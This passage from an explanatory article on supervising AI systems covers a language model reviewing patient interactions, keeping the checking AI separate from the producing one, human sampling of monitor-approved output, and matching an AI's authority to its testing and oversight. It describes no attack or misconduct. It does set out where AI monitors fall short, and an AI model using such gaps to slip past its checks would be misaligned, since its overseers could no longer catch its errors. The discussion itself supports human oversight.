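Software can do part of the monitoring. Doctronic's agreement provides for a language model to review all patient interactions, which physicians could not do at scale. A telecommunications architect told Bosch and colleagues that the AI that produces an output should be separate from the AI that checks it for errors, just as programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own code. Separation helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. People still need to check a sample of what the monitoring system approved,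 or they will learn only about the errors it can detect.

### How both forecasts can be right

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they are based on different assumptions about the task. People who expect looser supervision usually imagine a better system doing the same job, while those who expect supervision to become harder imagine organisations using better systems for longer, more varied and more consequential jobs. An organisation could therefore find supervision harder overall even if its systems made fewer errors on every existing task.

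Bosch and colleagues propose that trustworthiness depends on whether the authority an organisation gives its AI matches the testing, safeguards and human oversight in place. Too much authority creates danger, and too little creates unnecessary friction. They have not tested this hypothesis, but it fits the underwater vehicle and the Utah pilot. It implies that an organisation can loosen supervision of one task while tightening it for another.

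The evidence for loosening oversight is currently better on narrow tasks with known outcomes, where organisations can measure errors before and after people step back. The case for supervising agents more tightly relies more on argument and early studies, but waiting for better evidence could cause harm if the agents' mistakes are irreversible. If the bank replaces its fraud software with a more accurate version that does the same job, it can compare the two on past payments and perhaps refer fewer cases to its analysts. But if the replacement is an agent that questions customers and freezes their accounts, the bank should start again with a person approving each freeze.
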